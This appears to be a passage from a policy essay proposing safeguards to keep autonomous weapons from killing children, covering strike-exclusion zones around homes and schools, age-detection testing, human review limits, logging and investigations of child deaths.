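| Nobody can see the child | Excluded places | ICRC | No-attack zones around homes, schools and playgrounds |
| Nobody can see the child | Current target and no-strike lists | Existing duty to verify targets | An expiry date for every target |
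| Mistaken age | Holding fire in doubt | Provost, for soldiers | The same rule in a weapon's software |
| Mistaken age | Testing for bias | Geneva experts | Separate miss rates for children |
| Misread conduct | A person verifies each human target | Amoroso and Tamburrini | A limit on the time since the last look |
| Nominal review | Minimum time and a cap on approvals | Existing duty of precaution | The whole measure |
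| Nominal review | Second source of information | Existing duty to verify targets | The whole measure |
| Nominal review | Power to abort | ICRC, Human Rights Watch | Drills in which a child appears |
| Errors nobody learns from | Logs | Human Rights Watch, US Senate committee | Storage outside the weapon |
| Errors nobody learns from | Casualty records by age | UN monitors | Records for each method of selecting targets |
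| Errors nobody learns from | Investigation | Geneva draft of December 2025 | An inquiry into every child's death, with a deadline |

No new treaty will require any of these safeguards before the experts finish their work in 2028. According to Anews, the ICRC regretted that the November conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty.

### Children nobody can see

The ICRC proposes confining autonomous weapons to places without civilians. An army could apply this to children by loading the coordinates of homes, schools, playgrounds and water points into the weapon and programming it not to strike within a set distance of them.

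That distance has to cover the reach of the blast and any error in the drone's position. If fragments can kill at 30 metres and the drone may be 10 metres off course, each zone needs a radius of 40 metres and covers about 5,000 square metres. The zones around 200 homes would total a square kilometre, the area of a whole village. Where houses stand close together, their zones overlap, which leaves some open ground available but hardly any streets. Save the Children points out that children's smaller bodies and developing organs make these weapons more dangerous to them. An army that bases the distance on injuries to adults would therefore make the zones too small.

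The main drawback of the zones is that fighters who learn the rule will park among the houses. But the zones restrict only autonomous attacks, so the army could still use a weapon that a person guides if the attack complied with the ordinary rules. A drone that could no longer determine its position would have to break off its attack, because it might be inside a zone. Inspectors could compare the coordinates stored in the weapon with a current map before launch, and with the point of impact afterwards.

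Armies already keep no-strike lists of protected places, but the mistake at Minab was on the list of targets, where the school's entry was years out of date. To prevent such mistakes, the database could suspend every fixed target that an analyst has not checked against recent images in the past 90 days. If each check takes an hour, 1,000 targets need 1,000 hours of work every 90 days, or about two full-time analysts. That is a small staff for a force that can strike 1,000 targets in a day. An auditor could pick 50 entries at random and examine the images used to check them.

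Expiry dates work for buildings whose use changes slowly, but no list will show that a family moved into a warehouse last night.

### Mistaken age

Provost would require clearer evidence before soldiers fire at someone who may be a child. Software could apply his rule by labelling each person "adult", "child" or "unsure", and letting the weapon attack only if the label is "adult" and there are also grounds to treat that person as a fighter. The drawback is that the weapon would spare many young adult fighters and most people who cover their faces. An inspector could read the threshold in the software, then test whether the weapon applies it by having people of known age walk past the camera.

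The rule fails when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong identification, and only testing can establish how often that happens. According to Norway, the GGE elements still include a call for states to reduce bias, but software can score well overall even if it performs poorly on children. Testers should therefore publish how many children the software misses or mistakes for adults, with separate figures for different ages, distances and lighting conditions.

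These tests would have to be large. If the software recognises all 300 children in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. Four age groups, three distances and two levels of light make 24 combinations, which would take 7,200 separate encounters. Multiple frames of the same child would not count as separate encounters. The army would need many child volunteers, their parents' consent and footage of ordinary activities such as walking and playing. A public laboratory could keep the footage secret and run each manufacturer's software on it, much as NIST does with its photographs, so that manufacturers could not train their software on the test.

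### Misread conduct

Amoroso and Tamburrini propose that a person approve each target by default. The ICRC (2026) wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, so under its rules this safeguard would matter only for people in or near a targeted vehicle or building. If an army does use autonomous weapons to target people, verification should require someone to watch live video and record why the person is a lawful target, with a reason such as "firing at the checkpoint" rather than just "armed male".

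The approval also has to be recent. A child running at three metres a second covers 90 metres in half a minute, so a street that was empty when the reviewer approved the attack may not be empty at impact. If the last look came five seconds before impact, the child could have run only 15 metres. But five seconds is too short to judge conduct properly, so the reviewer has to start watching earlier and keep watching until impact.

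This safeguard would require an army to give up one of the main advantages of autonomy, because a weapon that loses its link to the reviewer would have to hold fire. Russian and Ukrainian forces already fly some drones on fibre-optic cables, which radio jamming does not affect, but the cable limits their range and can snag. The army would also need a reviewer for every drone on its final approach, so one person could not supervise the attacks of a whole swarm. Auditors could check compliance from the recorded times of the last image, the approval and the impact.

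For a child who is fighting, commanders could give reviewers the instruction in the Canadian doctrine.

### Review in name only

If an army requires at least ten minutes for each fixed target, a reviewer who works on targets for six hours a day can approve at most 36, and an army that wants to strike 1,000 in a day needs 28 reviewers. With only the minimum time, a commander in a hurry could keep the same reviewer at work for 16 hours and get 96 approvals. A daily cap of 36 per reviewer prevents that, but the army needs a larger staff or a slower campaign. Auditors could check the cap by counting each person's approvals in the system's records.

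A reviewer could also let the ten minutes pass without checking the target. Requiring a second source gives him something to examine, such as video from another angle or a recent report from someone in the area. The second source must not come from the system that proposed the target, and two analysts who read the same database entry count as one source. For a moving target, the army may have to send a second drone, and some targets will escape while it is on the way. The record of each attack should name both sources so that an auditor can check whether they were independent.

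Drills can show whether reviewers look for children. Airports insert pictures of fictional weapons into the X-ray images that security staff inspect. An army could likewise add recorded scenes with children to a reviewer's queue, in a training mode that cannot fire a weapon. The army would learn how often each reviewer misses a child, and children would appear often enough for reviewers to keep looking for them.

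Operators should practise aborting an attack in a separate drill. During a practice flight, an instructor reports a child beside the target and measures how long the drone takes to turn away. If that takes three seconds and the drone dives at 40 metres a second, a warning given in the last 120 metres would come too late. A slower dive would leave more time to abort but make the drone easier to shoot down.

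### Errors nobody learns from

The Senate committee's draft would require records of how an autonomous weapon selected its targets. Those records should include the software version, the target profile, the images, the confidence scores and every attempt to approve or abort the attack. A drone that explodes destroys whatever it has stored, so it has to transmit the record first. Transmission takes bandwidth, and an enemy who intercepts the record could learn secrets from it, although encryption would reduce this risk. An auditor could compare the number of drones launched with the number of complete records.

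UN monitors already record child casualties, but their categories do not show whether software selected the target. An army could record this for its own strikes, along with the age of each person killed or injured. To do this, the army would need people to visit the site or talk to families and hospital staff, which is expensive and sometimes impossible during fighting. Outside groups such as Airwars could compare the army's count with their own.

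The United States disputes how the UN treats such deaths. Its delegate told the Security Council in June that the incidental killing of civilians by state forces is not a "grave violation", and that the Secretary-General's report reinforced the American decision to disengage from Frazier's office. She was right that such a killing can be lawful, but an army has to count lawful deaths too to learn whether a weapon kills more children than its planners expected.

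Under the December 2025 draft in Geneva, states are to investigate incidents that may involve violations. With autonomous weapons, states should investigate every child's death, because a software fault can kill a child without anyone breaking the law. The army would suspend the software version until engineers had ruled out such a fault, and would publish a summary of the inquiry by a fixed date. Without a deadline, a government can withhold a report, as the Pentagon has reportedly done with its inquiry into Minab. Suspension would ground every drone that uses the same version, which would give commanders a reason not to report a child's death, so the investigators should not answer to those commanders.

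### The two-hour flight again

Under the proposed safeguards, the officer who wanted to send a drone over a village for two hours would have to change nearly all of his plan. The morning's video would be too old to rely on. He would have to end the flight before school let out or keep the drone away from the roads children take home. The drone would need a camera link, a way to abort, and software that detects people.

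A gun truck usually has a crew, and the drone will kill them even though its target profile describes only the truck. Verifying human targets would achieve little if it excluded people inside vehicles, so, as another extension, the crew should count as targets too. The table shows which attacks would remain.

| Where the gun truck is | May the drone attack? |
|---|---|
| In a village street, whether or not children are in view | No, because homes are too close |
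| Parked at the school | No |
| On open ground outside the village, empty, with nobody nearby | Yes, without a person approving that truck, if recent information and the drone's camera both show nobody nearby |
| On open ground, with an adult crew | Yes, if a reviewer confirms from live video and a second source that they are fighters, and can still abort |
| On open ground, with a crew but no working link | No |
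| On open ground, with a gunner who may be fourteen | Only if a person decides that defending someone requires it |

Only the attack on the empty truck is autonomous in the strict sense, because in the other permitted attacks a person chooses the particular truck. Even that attack might break the ICRC's proposed rule on military objectives by nature, since a pickup with a machine gun bolted to it fits that category less clearly than a tank does.

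The hardest case for these safeguards is a truck in the street that is firing at the officer's own soldiers. The drone is not allowed to attack it on its own, but a pilot or gunner still could, as long as the expected harm to the people in the houses was not excessive. If the enemy had jammed the radio links and no other weapon was in range, the soldiers might have to hold out or withdraw, and some could die. An army that accepts the safeguards has to accept this risk. After losing a few trucks on open ground, the armed group would probably keep the rest among the houses, and the drone would circle for its allotted time without attacking anything.
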